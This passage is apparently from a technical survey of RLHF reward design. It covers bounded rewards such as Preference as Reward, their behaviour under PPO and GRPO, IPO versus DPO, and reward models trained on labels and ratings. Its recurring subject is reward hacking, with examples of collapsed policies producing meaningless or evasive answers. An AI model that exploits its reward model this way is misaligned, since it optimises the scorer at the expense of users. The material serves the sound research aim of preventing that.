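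Averaging over several reference answers also widens the curve. With reference scores of −2, 0 and 2, the slope is 0.15 at a score of 0 and 0.018 at a score of 5, compared with 0.25 and 0.007 for a single reference answer that scores 0. The reward therefore flattens at a higher score on prompts where the reference model's answers vary a lot in quality.

Fu and colleagues tried other S-shaped curves, including σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the centred score. This curve also runs from 0 to 1, but its slope is only 0.0004 at z = 0 and peaks at 0.75 at z = 3, where it is about 17 times as steep as PAR. The policy trained with it had a lower win rate early in training and showed reward hacking later. A fixed interval is therefore not enough to prevent reward hacking, because the reward can still be steepest at scores where the reward model is unreliable. They recommend a reward that rises quickly and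 then levels off gradually, because they consider low scores safer to optimise than high ones.

### What saturation costs

Raising an answer's centred score from 0 to 2 increases its reward by 0.38, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016. Training therefore only weakly favours an excellent answer over a very good one.

PAR also flattens at very low scores, so it barely rewards improvement there, while the log-sigmoid still does. At first the policy gives few answers that score this low, but if training goes wrong and most answers do, almost nothing except the KL penalty pulls the policy back.

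Losing detail among high scores matters less if the detail is unreliable. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's predicted chance of winning with the win rates that a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, assigned to the same policies. The two rose together until the predicted chance reached about 0.8. Above that, higher predictions did not reliably indicate better actual quality.

However, the sigmoid is still fairly steep at a reward of 0.8, which corresponds to a centred score of 1.39. The slope there is 0.16, or 64% of its maximum. The policy can still gain up to 0.2 in reward by moving further into the unreliable range. With the KL coefficient β = 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, a gain of 0.2 is enough to offset the penalty for a KL divergence of 40. PAR therefore weakens the incentive to exploit high scores only well after they have stopped being informative.

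Saturation also weakens any penalty that developers subtract before applying the sigmoid. The paper's implementation does this, deducting points from the raw scores of answers over a length limit. For an answer with a centred score of 8, deducting 2 points lowers the final reward by only 0.002. Subtracting the penalty after the sigmoid would keep its full effect.

### The main comparison

For the main experiment, Fu and colleagues used Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter open model from Google, and UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. After removing long texts and inconsistent pairs, they had about 33,000 training examples. They trained the starting model for two passes on the preferred answers and fitted a reward model that ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly. They then trained each policy with PPO for one pass through the prompts.

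DeepSeek-V3 compared the policies' answers with those of the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length, because judges tend to favour long answers. A policy that had learned nothing would score about 50%.

| Method | What it does | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PAR | sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% |
| Min-max scaling | rescales scores using the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
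| Averaged reward models | averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Log-sigmoid | log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% |
| Untransformed score | uses the raw score | about 0% |
| Clipping | limits scores to one standard deviation around a running mean | about 0% |
| Standardising | subtracts a running mean and divides by a running standard deviation | about 0% |
| Squared score penalty | penalises large scores while fitting the reward model | about 0% |
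| Separate length head | fits length separately and discards that part of the score | about 0% |

A win rate near 0% means training ruined the policy. One policy trained on raw scores was asked for slides on microchips in aerospace and produced a stream of technical and ornamental words with almost no meaning. Another was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas and produced lengthy praise of Caribbean beaches but no prices.

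PAR's lead over min-max scaling is small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so chance could move each win rate by a point or two. The difference became clearer when Fu and colleagues trained with the three best methods for a second pass. The win rates for min-max scaling and averaged reward models fell, while PAR's stayed high.

The averaged reward models did far better than clipping, even though their scores were unbounded. Bounding the reward was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a usable policy in this experiment.

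### Why clipping failed and a fixed ceiling helped

The clipping method limits every reward, but the limits shift as the policy's scores change. If the running mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, rewards lie between −2 and 2. Once the policy has raised the mean to 10, they lie between 8 and 12. PPO subtracts a predicted reward from each answer's actual reward, so a reward of 12 when the prediction is 10 has the same effect as a reward of 2 when the prediction is 0. The incentive to raise the score therefore never weakens around the current average. Standardising has the same problem, because it moves the zero point up each time the policy's scores rise.

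PAR measures every answer against a fixed reference model. As the policy's scores rise above the reference scores, the reward's slope falls, so the policy has less incentive to raise them further. Under min-max scaling, the lowest score stays fixed while the highest rises, so the interval widens and each extra point adds less reward. If scores have so far ranged from −10 to 5, a point adds 0.067, and if the maximum later reaches 20, a point adds 0.033. But the reward is still linear within the interval, which may be why the policy deteriorated in the second pass.

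In a separate test, Fu and colleagues capped the raw score at a fixed value, for example by counting any score above 5 as 5. This reduced reward hacking without a sigmoid or a reference answer. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also helped, lowering the reward model's scores and raising the win rate.

The second result complicates the main comparison, which used the much weaker coefficient of 0.005 for every method. The same KL penalty has more effect when the reward is smaller. Near a centred score of 0, PAR's slope is 0.25, so one extra point of raw score adds only about 0.25 to the reward. This gives the same balance between reward and penalty as training on raw scores with β = 0.02. The equivalent β rises to 0.11 at a centred score of 3 and 0.75 at 5, while for a policy trained on raw scores it stays at 0.005.

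Some of PAR's advantage may therefore come from a stronger effective KL penalty, which a developer could also get by raising β. The setting was also unfavorable to the log-sigmoid, whose slope at the start is above 0.5. Wang and colleagues, who proposed it, never used a β below 0.02 in their helpfulness experiments. Fu and colleagues also tuned the training settings to keep the reward model's score growing, which suits a study of reward hacking but disadvantages the unbounded methods. Comparing the methods at equal KL distances, as Wang and colleagues did, would show how much the shape of the curve contributes on its own.

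The log-sigmoid's result at least suggests that an upper bound alone is a weak safeguard when the KL penalty is small. In the abstract they presented at a 2025 conference, Fu and colleagues asked only for an "upper bounded" reward, which the log-sigmoid satisfies, but in the later version they ask for a bounded one.

### Does bounding the reward steady the critic?

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict at each token the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Every token receives a small KL penalty, and the last token also receives the answer's score. The critic learns by minimising squared errors, so a few extreme scores can dominate its training, and its poor predictions then make the policy's updates erratic.

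In the paper's training curves, the critic's loss was lower and steadier with PAR than with raw scores. Part of this difference comes from the scale of the rewards. Dividing all rewards by 10 divides the squared errors by 100, even if the critic's predictions are no more accurate relative to the rewards.

Fu and colleagues also offer a theorem. If the reward at every token is between −1 and 1, then

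variance of the return ≤ 1 / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each token of delay. The proof adds up the largest possible rewards. A reward of 1 at every token, forever, would give a return of 1/(1 − γ), so the return must lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). A quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, which yields the bound.

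The paper's experiments used γ = 0.999, which makes the variance bound one million. This allows a standard deviation of 1,000, even though the return's main component is a single number between 0 and 1. Applying the w²/4 rule directly to that number gives a much tighter variance bound of 0.25, whatever the discount. By comparison, raw scores with a standard deviation of 3 have a variance of 9.

The theorem's assumption covers the KL penalties as well as the score. At β = 0.005 this is a mild requirement, since a single token's penalty reaches 1 only if the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to it differ by 200. At β = 0.1 a difference of 10 is enough. The simpler variance limit of 0.25 applies only to the score, and the KL penalties add variance that the sigmoid doesn't reduce.

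Neither bound explains PAR's results against other bounded rewards, because min-max scaling and the badly placed curve that led to reward hacking also keep the final reward between 0 and 1.

A January 2026 version of the paper added a second theorem about the policy's updates. It concerns a simulated rater who compares the new answer with the reference answer and returns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with a win probability of σ(z). Among all rewards with the same average as this rater's verdicts, σ(z) gives the updates the lowest variance. This is correct, because using a known probability as the reward is always less noisy than drawing a 1 or 0 with that probability. But raw scores, min-max scaling and the log-sigmoid all have different averages, so the theorem doesn't apply to comparisons between PAR and any of them.

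### Other models and training methods

Fu and colleagues later tested PAR on four base models, using about 43,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data and the language model GPT-5-nano as the judge. They trained with PPO, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and GRPO. A2C is simpler than PPO and also has a critic, but it doesn't limit the size of each policy update. GRPO has no critic.

| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
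|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | raw scores: slow decline after 10,000 steps; PAR: steady improvement | raw scores fell to 40%; PAR held near 74% | both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | raw scores fell to 0%; PAR stable | raw scores fell to 0%; PAR improved modestly | both declined slightly late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | raw scores collapsed; PAR stayed above 60% | both stable | raw scores fell from 68% to 52%; PAR ended near 62% |
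| Qwen3-4B-Base | both improved gradually | both stable, with little improvement | raw scores reached 84%, PAR 81% |

PAR made the largest difference where training on raw scores collapsed, which happened only with PPO and A2C. It made little difference on Qwen3-4B-Base under any method. Fu and colleagues suspect that this model had already been trained for reasoning, which may have made it less sensitive to the shape of the reward.

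Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, was often a strong competitor. It reached about 74% on Llama3.1-8B, compared with 62% for PAR under GRPO, and about 77% on Qwen3-4B-Base, where A2C barely improved the policy. PAR with PPO did better than Direct Preference Optimization on Gemma2-2B.

To check the automatic judge, two of the paper's authors compared 200 pairs of answers from the PPO run with PAR on Gemma2-2B. One preferred the policy's answer in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. They agreed with each other on 78.0% of pairs, only slightly more often than they each agreed with GPT-5-nano (75.5% and 75.0%). However, the sample included no policies trained on raw scores, and a judge that is reliable on ordinary answers could still misjudge heavily optimised ones. The comparison therefore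 supports PAR's win rate but doesn't test the size of its advantage.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for peak performance. A developer who stopped training on raw scores at exactly the right moment would get a policy about as good. With PAR the win rate stays high for longer, so the choice of stopping point matters less. The reward also levels off during this period, which helps developers decide when to stop without running an outside benchmark. Reward hacking can still occur if training continues long enough, and the experiments covered only dialogue data.

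### What GRPO does to the sigmoid

PAR probably has less effect under GRPO because GRPO undoes part of the transformation. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and converts their rewards u into advantages, which determine how strongly the policy moves towards or away from each answer:

advantage = (u − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adding a constant to all rewards in a group, or multiplying them by one, leaves the advantages unchanged apart from the effect of ε. Min-max scaling with limits shared by the whole group would therefore do nothing. A sigmoid bends the scale, and this bending survives, as two groups of four answers show.

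| Centred scores | Advantages from raw scores | Advantages from PAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 10 | −0.82, −0.57, −0.32, 1.70 | −1.49, −0.25, 0.55, 1.19 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.64, 0.05, 0.68, 0.91 |

In the first group, the suspiciously high score of 10 has less influence, and the policy now moves towards the answer scoring 2 instead of away from it. This useful effect depends only on the shape of the curve.

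In the second group, all four answers are on the flat part of the sigmoid, where their rewards differ by no more than 0.0024. Such differences would hardly move the policy under PPO, but GRPO divides them by their equally small standard deviation and makes a full-sized update. Scores of 10, 11, 12 and 13 would give nearly the same advantages, because the upper tail of the sigmoid has the same shape everywhere. With ε at 10^−6, the default in some software, the advantages shrink to half their size only when the scores reach about 13. GRPO therefore removes almost all of the fading in the incentive as the policy pulls ahead of the reference model, which is what distinguishes PAR from clipping under PPO.

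GRPO also removes any gain from a stronger effective KL penalty. In the paper's implementation, the penalty is a separate term in the loss, and the advantages have a standard deviation of about 1 regardless of the size of the rewards, so shrinking the rewards doesn't change the balance between the penalty and the advantages.

Other work has found the same amplification of small differences. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) cites an earlier finding that normalising within groups can turn minimal differences in reward into "illusory advantages". *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that earn a small bonus for predicting what they will observe next. When every attempt in a group fails its task, the attempts differ mainly in this bonus, so it determines the whole update however small its weight. If the bonus saturates at the same value for all attempts, it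 no longer affects the update, and any remaining difference in reward determines the update instead. Similarly, if a developer adds PAR to a second reward, such as one for format, the format reward could determine the updates once all the answers comfortably beat the reference answers.

When scores saturate fully, no differences between them remain to amplify. In *PAPO* (2026), a model trained with rewards of 0 or 1 got no training signal from groups of answers that were all right or all wrong. The share of answers without a signal rose from about 40% to 69% during training, and accuracy stopped improving at about the same time.

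One remedy is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group mean, so PAR's small differences would stay small. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the division also makes each advantage depend non-linearly on all the rewards in the group. Dividing by a constant fixed in advance, as Weng and colleagues did for image and video generators, would also preserve the fading incentive.

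Some methods compare answers with one another instead of with a reference model. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline in which a judge compares every pair of answers in a group, and each answer's win rate becomes its reward. This reward also lies between 0 and 1, but it never saturates, because the opponents improve along with the policy and the average win rate stays at 50%. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, which also compares attempts within a group, bounds its fitted scores with a tanh. The bound keeps the preference reward small enough that an attempt that passes the tests always gets a higher reward than one that fails them, which no weight on an unbounded score could guarantee.

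An independent test of PAR under GRPO found a small benefit. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *GEOALIGN*, used PAR as a baseline for their own method, training two Qwen3 models on dialogue with eight answers per prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, a language-model judge gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model 0.849 with PAR and 0.835 with plain GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.876 with PAR and 0.867 with plain GRPO.

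They also trained both models on mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1. PAR should make no difference here, because an increasing function maps two values to two values, and GRPO normalises both versions to the same advantages. The smaller model's accuracy was 39.3% with PAR and 39.8% without it, and the larger model's was 55.0% with PAR and 54.8% without it. These gaps roughly indicate how much results vary between training runs. The dialogue gains are only a little larger, although the two scales aren't directly comparable.

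Zhou and colleagues then corrupted 5% of the dialogue rewards by giving poor answers the highest reward in their group and good answers the lowest. The smaller model's average reward-model score fell from 0.0841 to 0.0824 with PAR and from 0.0839 to 0.0826 without it, so PAR gave no extra protection. A bound can limit how far a false reward lies outside the normal range, but these false rewards were already within it.

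## Identity Preference Optimization: a bounded objective without a reward model

Preference as Reward uses a reward model to estimate an answer's chance of beating a reference answer. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) maximises nearly the same chance, but trains the policy directly on recorded preferences, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to fix a weakness in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an earlier method that also trains directly on preferences.

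### DPO and its implicit reward

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, in which each answer's reference probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and divided by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Any policy is therefore optimal for some reward, and *Direct Preference Optimization* calls the first term the policy's implicit reward. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Let h be the difference between their log-ratios:

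h = log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

The score gap is then βh, and the pairwise loss becomes −log σ(βh). Developers can minimise this loss by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed set of pairs. At the start of training, h is 0 because the policy is a copy of the reference model. If h is 2, training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one by e², or about 7.4.

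DPO keeps the flaw that makes fitted reward scores infinite when raters agree: the loss on such a pair keeps falling as h grows.

### The Psi objective

Azar and colleagues describe both methods as special cases of one problem:

maximise: average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, and y′ comes from μ, the model that generated the answers in the preference data. The probability that raters prefer y to y′ is p, and Ψ can be any function that never decreases. The paper's symbol for the penalty weight β is τ.

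Suppose Ψ is the logit and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. The logit of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) is r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant. The optimal policy is therefore the same as with training on raw scores or with DPO. Azar and colleagues also prove that training on raw scores and DPO share an optimum when raters don't follow Bradley-Terry, as long as the pairwise loss has a finite minimum.

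The logit has no upper limit, and it rises steeply as the probability approaches 1. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the logit as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO instead uses the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, under which the first improvement adds 0.009 and the second adds 0.41. The reward for an answer is then its average chance of beating an answer drawn from μ, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

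*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents IPO as ordinary RLHF with a different reward and draws opponents from the reference model. With this choice of opponents, Preference as Reward has the same optimal policy as IPO if it uses enough reference answers and its reward model predicts preferences correctly.

### Two answers, one always preferred

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and raters always prefer A. The logit of 1 is infinite, so the optimal DPO policy always gives A, however large the KL penalty's weight β is.

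Under IPO, A meets another copy of A half the time, with a 50% chance of winning, and meets B the other half, with a 100% chance. Its reward is 0.75, and by the same reasoning B's is 0.25. The optimal probability of A is

e^(0.75/β) / (e^(0.75/β) + e^(0.25/β)) = σ(0.5/β)

If raters prefer A with probability p instead, the rewards differ by p − 0.5, and the optimal probability of A is σ((p − 0.5)/β). The table gives this probability for p = 1 and p = 0.8.

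| β | DPO, unanimous | IPO, unanimous | DPO, 80% | IPO, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 51.2% | 53.5% | 50.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 62.2% | 80.0% | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% | 99.9999% | 95.3% |

The same β restrains IPO more than DPO even when raters disagree, because IPO's rewards cover a narrower range. When raters are split almost evenly, the logit rises four times as fast as the probability, so IPO with a given β behaves like DPO with a β four times as large. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning β separately for each method.

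Preference data are often unanimous, even though truly unanimous preferences may be rare. If 80% of raters prefer A and three of them label the pair, all three choose A 51% of the time. If only one rater labels the pair, the data are always unanimous. Azar and colleagues think that policies trained with a reward model have been less affected by this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although developers can still stop training early.

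*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) excludes the unanimous case from its results on how far preferences can depart from Bradley-Terry, because those results require finite log-odds.

### Deriving the squared loss

Under the optimal IPO policy, each answer's log-ratio equals its reward divided by β, plus a constant. For any two answers y and y′, therefore,

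h = (reward of y − reward of y′) / β

A policy could learn this by minimising the squared difference between the two sides, but the rewards are unknown. Azar and colleagues replace the difference in rewards with a single label I, which is 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if it lost:

average of (h − I/β)²

The label I is a poor estimate of the difference in rewards on any one pair. In the example above, I is always 1 when A is compared with B, but their rewards differ by only 0.5. But the errors cancel over the whole dataset, because h is a function of y minus the same function of y′, and both answers come from μ. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy.

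Each recorded preference can be entered twice, once with the preferred answer first (I = 1) and once with it second (I = 0). Averaging the two gives

½(h − 1/β)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

L = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the IPO loss on a pair is smallest at the target h = 5, where training has multiplied the preferred answer's odds by about 148. DPO's gradient would still widen the gap at that point, whereas IPO's is zero there and narrows any larger gap. However, a few badly fitted pairs can have more influence under IPO, because the gradient of its squared loss with respect to h grows in proportion to the distance from the target, while DPO's never exceeds β.

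The target applies to each label, so the fitted gap can be smaller or larger than the target. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, the weighted average of the targets 5 and −5 is 3, so the loss is smallest at h = 3. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each, the three gaps can't all be 5, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The best fit is 3.33 for each neighbouring pair and 6.67 for A and C. If all three started with equal probabilities, the trained policy would give A 96.4% of the time, B 3.4% and C 0.1%.

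### Which quantities the method bounds

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the log-ratios of two answers can differ by at most 1/β under the optimal policy. Their odds can therefore change by a factor of at most about 22,000 at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 the limit is e^100, which is too large to matter in practice. The target gap, 1/(2β), is also finite for any fixed β and grows without limit as β approaches 0.

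The policy's individual log-ratios have no fixed limits, because the loss depends only on the difference between two of them. Values of 4 and −1 fit a target difference of 5 just as well as −1 and −6 do. In the second case, both answers have become less likely, and the probability they lost has gone to answers outside the pair. Wills and colleagues point out that the same can happen with DPO.

Azar and colleagues give an example in which the reference model can produce three answers but the preference data contain only two. Infinitely many policies then minimise the IPO loss, because the third answer can have any probability. Their proof that the minimum is unique requires the data to cover every answer the reference model can give, and no preference dataset for a language model comes close to doing so.

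*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that IPO resolves over-optimisation because its preferences are bounded, while DPO's implicit reward is unbounded. The bound keeps the KL penalty effective in the objective, but the loss doesn't enforce that penalty on answers missing from the data. IPO also doesn't produce a score between 0 and 1 that a developer could use in a filter, because its implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, is no more bounded than DPO's.

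### The choice of opponents

IPO rewards an answer only for its average chance of winning, which has a clear meaning even when raters don't follow Bradley-Terry. Wills and colleagues show that preferences fit that model if and only if, for any three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A sum to zero. If each of those happens 75% of the time, the sum is 3.3. Neither IPO's gaps nor reward scores can reproduce such a cycle, but each answer in it still has an average chance of winning.

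But that average depends on the opponents. Suppose A beats B 40% of the time and always beats C, while B beats C 60% of the time. IPO then rewards A more than B if C makes up over 20% of the answers from μ, and less if C is rarer. Adding weak answers to the dataset can therefore change which strong answer the policy prefers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies how the choice of sampled comparisons affects the solutions of IPO and DPO, says that little is known about IPO.

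One option is to let the opponents change with the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this by drawing both answers from the current policy and labelling them with a trained preference model. It proves that the resulting optimum is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy could do better against it, counting both that policy's chance of winning and its KL penalty. This version needs a preference model and fresh samples, so it loses much of IPO's simplicity.

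### The original experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on invented answers, without a language model. In the first experiment, the policy was three adjustable numbers, one per answer, and the data were the three consistent comparisons described above. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. At every β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always gave the top answer, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

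In the second experiment, one of three answers never wins a comparison. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove this answer's probability to 0 at every β, whereas under IPO the probability depended on β. The dataset printed in the paper can't produce this result, because it contains only two contradictory comparisons between the other two answers, so neither loss would change the third answer's score. The result would make sense if the third answer had lost a comparison, which is common in real data.

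The third experiment used four answers with partly circular preferences. Answer 4 beat each of the others in 75% of comparisons. Answer 1 beat answer 2 in 99% of comparisons but lost to answers 3 and 4 in 75%. At β = 0.1, IPO chose answer 4 and DPO chose answer 1. The paper attributes DPO's choice to the extreme 99% preference. But if raters compare all pairs equally often and the reference policy is uniform, a fully trained DPO policy ranks answers by their average win rate. Answer 4 averages 75% and answer 1 averages 50%, so DPO should also choose answer 4. Uneven sampling or incomplete training may explain the difference.

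### Comparisons on language models

With careful tuning, IPO and DPO perform about equally well. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared them with six related methods, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged 500 of its summaries. DPO won 91.2% of the comparisons and IPO 91.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

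On general instructions, with Mistral 7B as the base model, IPO had the highest length-adjusted win rate of the eight methods on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO did best with the same model on a second benchmark, ArenaHard. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that most claimed advantages of one method over another disappear after tuning. The difference was larger between methods that compare two answers, such as DPO and IPO, and methods that score each answer separately.

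These comparisons take each method at its best setting, so they don't test IPO's theoretical advantage, which should appear when training runs too long or β is badly chosen.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for setting the same target for every pair, because this exaggerates the difference between nearly equal answers and understates the difference between clearly unequal ones. Labeling each pair several times would correct this, since disagreement among the labels lowers the average target, but most pairs have only one label.

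A fixed target may also be too small to reverse a wrong ranking in the reference model. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove that this happens whenever the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability. At β = 0.1 the target is 5. If the reference model makes the rejected answer e^8 (about 3,000) times as likely as the preferred one, a policy with zero IPO loss still makes it e^3 (about 20) times as likely. Halving β would raise the target to 10 and reverse this ranking, but also move the policy further from the reference model on every other pair. Chen and colleagues suggest setting the target for each pair according to the reference model's log-ratio.

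DPO has no such limit in theory when raters are unanimous, but it rarely reverses rankings in practice. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Anthropic's preference data. At its lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

Correcting more rankings doesn't necessarily produce better answers, either. Early in training, the Pythia model's ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model moved further from the reference model, its accuracy kept rising but its win rate fell.

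## Scores learned from ratings and yes/no labels

IPO and the methods before it learn from comparisons, which show that one answer is better than another but not whether either is good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives an example in which two answers to a grammar question both correctly chose "has sent" and explained why. A reward model trained with the pairwise loss gave them raw scores of 0.24 and −1.12. A sigmoid turns these into 0.56 and 0.25, so the second answer looks poor although it is correct.

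Developers can recalibrate such a model after training, or they can collect labels for each answer on its own, either good-or-bad verdicts or ratings on a scale.

### Cross-entropy on good/bad labels

Suppose raters mark each answer as good (y = 1) or bad (y = 0). A sigmoid turns the raw score r into s = σ(r), and training minimises the cross-entropy:

L = −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s)

The loss is −log s for a good answer and −log(1 − s) for a bad one, where s is the score after the sigmoid. Like Llama 2's safety labels, these labels fix the offset that comparisons leave undetermined. Squashing scores with a sigmoid inside the pairwise loss caps the differences the model can express, but this loss has no such cap because it never subtracts one squashed score from another.

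With enough labels, the best score for an answer is the share of raters who would call it good. If that share is p, the average loss is

−p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

Its derivative, −p/s + (1 − p)/(1 − s), is zero exactly when s = p. Squared error has the same property. Averaging (s − y)² over the raters gives

(s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the score, so the best choice is again s = p. A loss that is smallest when the model gives the true probability is called a proper scoring rule. Absolute error, |s − y|, isn't one. The table shows the average loss for an answer that 80% of raters would call good.

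| Score given | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.592 | 0.200 | 0.440 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.320 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.196 | 0.206 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Under absolute error, the model minimizes its expected loss by predicting 0 or 1, whichever label is more likely. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the model becomes certain of the wrong label, while squared error never exceeds 1 on a single label. Confident mistakes and incorrect labels therefore add less to the loss under squared error.

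A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibration on new answers. It rewards the true probability on average over many labels, but a typical training answer has only one label, which a large network can memorise.

### Why clean labels still push the raw score outward

For a good answer, the cross-entropy is −log σ(r). This is the pairwise loss with the raw score in place of the score gap, so training pushes r upward without limit. For a bad answer, training pushes r downward in the same way.

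The same happens across a whole dataset if some weights w and constant b give every good answer a positive raw score and every bad answer a negative one. The squashed scores stay between 0 and 1 but cluster near those two values, even for answers that a larger group of raters would have disagreed about.

Squared error slows the growth of raw scores but doesn't stop it. If the raw score of one good answer starts at 0 and follows the gradient for 1,000 units of time, it reaches 6.9 under cross-entropy and 4.1 under squared error, which the sigmoid maps to 0.999 and 0.984. But squared error also corrects bad mistakes slowly, because its gradient includes the slope of the sigmoid. If a good answer has a raw score of −6, the gradient pushing it up has a magnitude of 0.998 under cross-entropy and only 0.005 under squared error.

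As with pairwise comparisons, disagreement among raters keeps the raw score that minimizes the loss finite. Label smoothing also keeps it finite, but the developer then sets the model's highest confidence by hand.

### The probability of a "yes" token

A language model can also score an answer without a new scoring head. The developer shows it the prompt and the answer, asks whether the answer is good, and reads the probability that the next word is "yes". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 20%, dividing the first by their sum gives a score of 0.75.

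The unembedding layer computes a number z for each possible word and turns these numbers into probabilities. The normalised score is

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)) = σ(z_yes − z_no)

Since each z is a weighted sum of the entries of the last hidden state, this is a sigmoid scoring head in which w is the difference between the weights for "yes" and those for "no". Cross-entropy training therefore has the same optimum as before, and clean labels still push z_yes − z_no away from zero. The advantage over a new scoring head, which starts with arbitrary weights, is that the language model has already learned how people use "yes" and "no".

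The probability also ranks answers that would get the same word, such as two answers with scores of 0.55 and 0.95 that would both get a "yes". Without further training, though, nothing ensures that 95% of answers with a score of 0.95 are good.

### Regression on ratings

Ratings can take more than two values. In regression, the scoring head's raw output f predicts the rating directly, and training minimises the squared error (f − rating)². The expected error is lowest when f equals the average rating people would give.

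Training a model to predict ratings directly removes the pairwise loss's pressure to keep pushing scores apart. If every rater gives an answer 4 out of 4, the best output is exactly 4, and a prediction of 5 is penalized as much as a prediction of 3. A new answer could still get 4.3, but the developer can clip the output to the rating scale. A sigmoid scaled to run from 0 to 4 would enforce the limits, but training on an answer rated 4 would again push the raw score up without limit, because the output would reach 4 only at an infinite raw score.

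Dividing predicted ratings by 4 usually gives scores between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.75 means an average rating of 3, not a 75% chance that the answer is good. An average also doesn't show how much raters disagree. An answer that everyone rates 2 gets the same score as one that half the raters rate 0 and half rate 4.

### Comparing regression with the pairwise loss

Until 2024, public datasets didn't contain both ratings and comparisons of the same answers, so nobody could say which trained the better reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes its experiment as the first to test the two on matched data. For each prompt, three to five annotators rated two answers on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as too bad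 to compare.

The researchers collected real preferences because converting ratings into preferences had worked poorly in their early tests. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar preferences. They removed the 10% of pairs in which these three were more than two points apart, and the 22% in which the average rounded to zero. That left 6,766 pairs for training. Agreement among annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of this rise is automatic, since the procedure removes the judgments that disagree.

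All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter open model from Meta. The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. A model's RewardBench score is its average accuracy over four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
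| Pairwise loss | 91.5 |
| Pairwise loss with a margin | 91.5 |
| Pairwise loss multiplied by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then pairwise loss | 92.7 |
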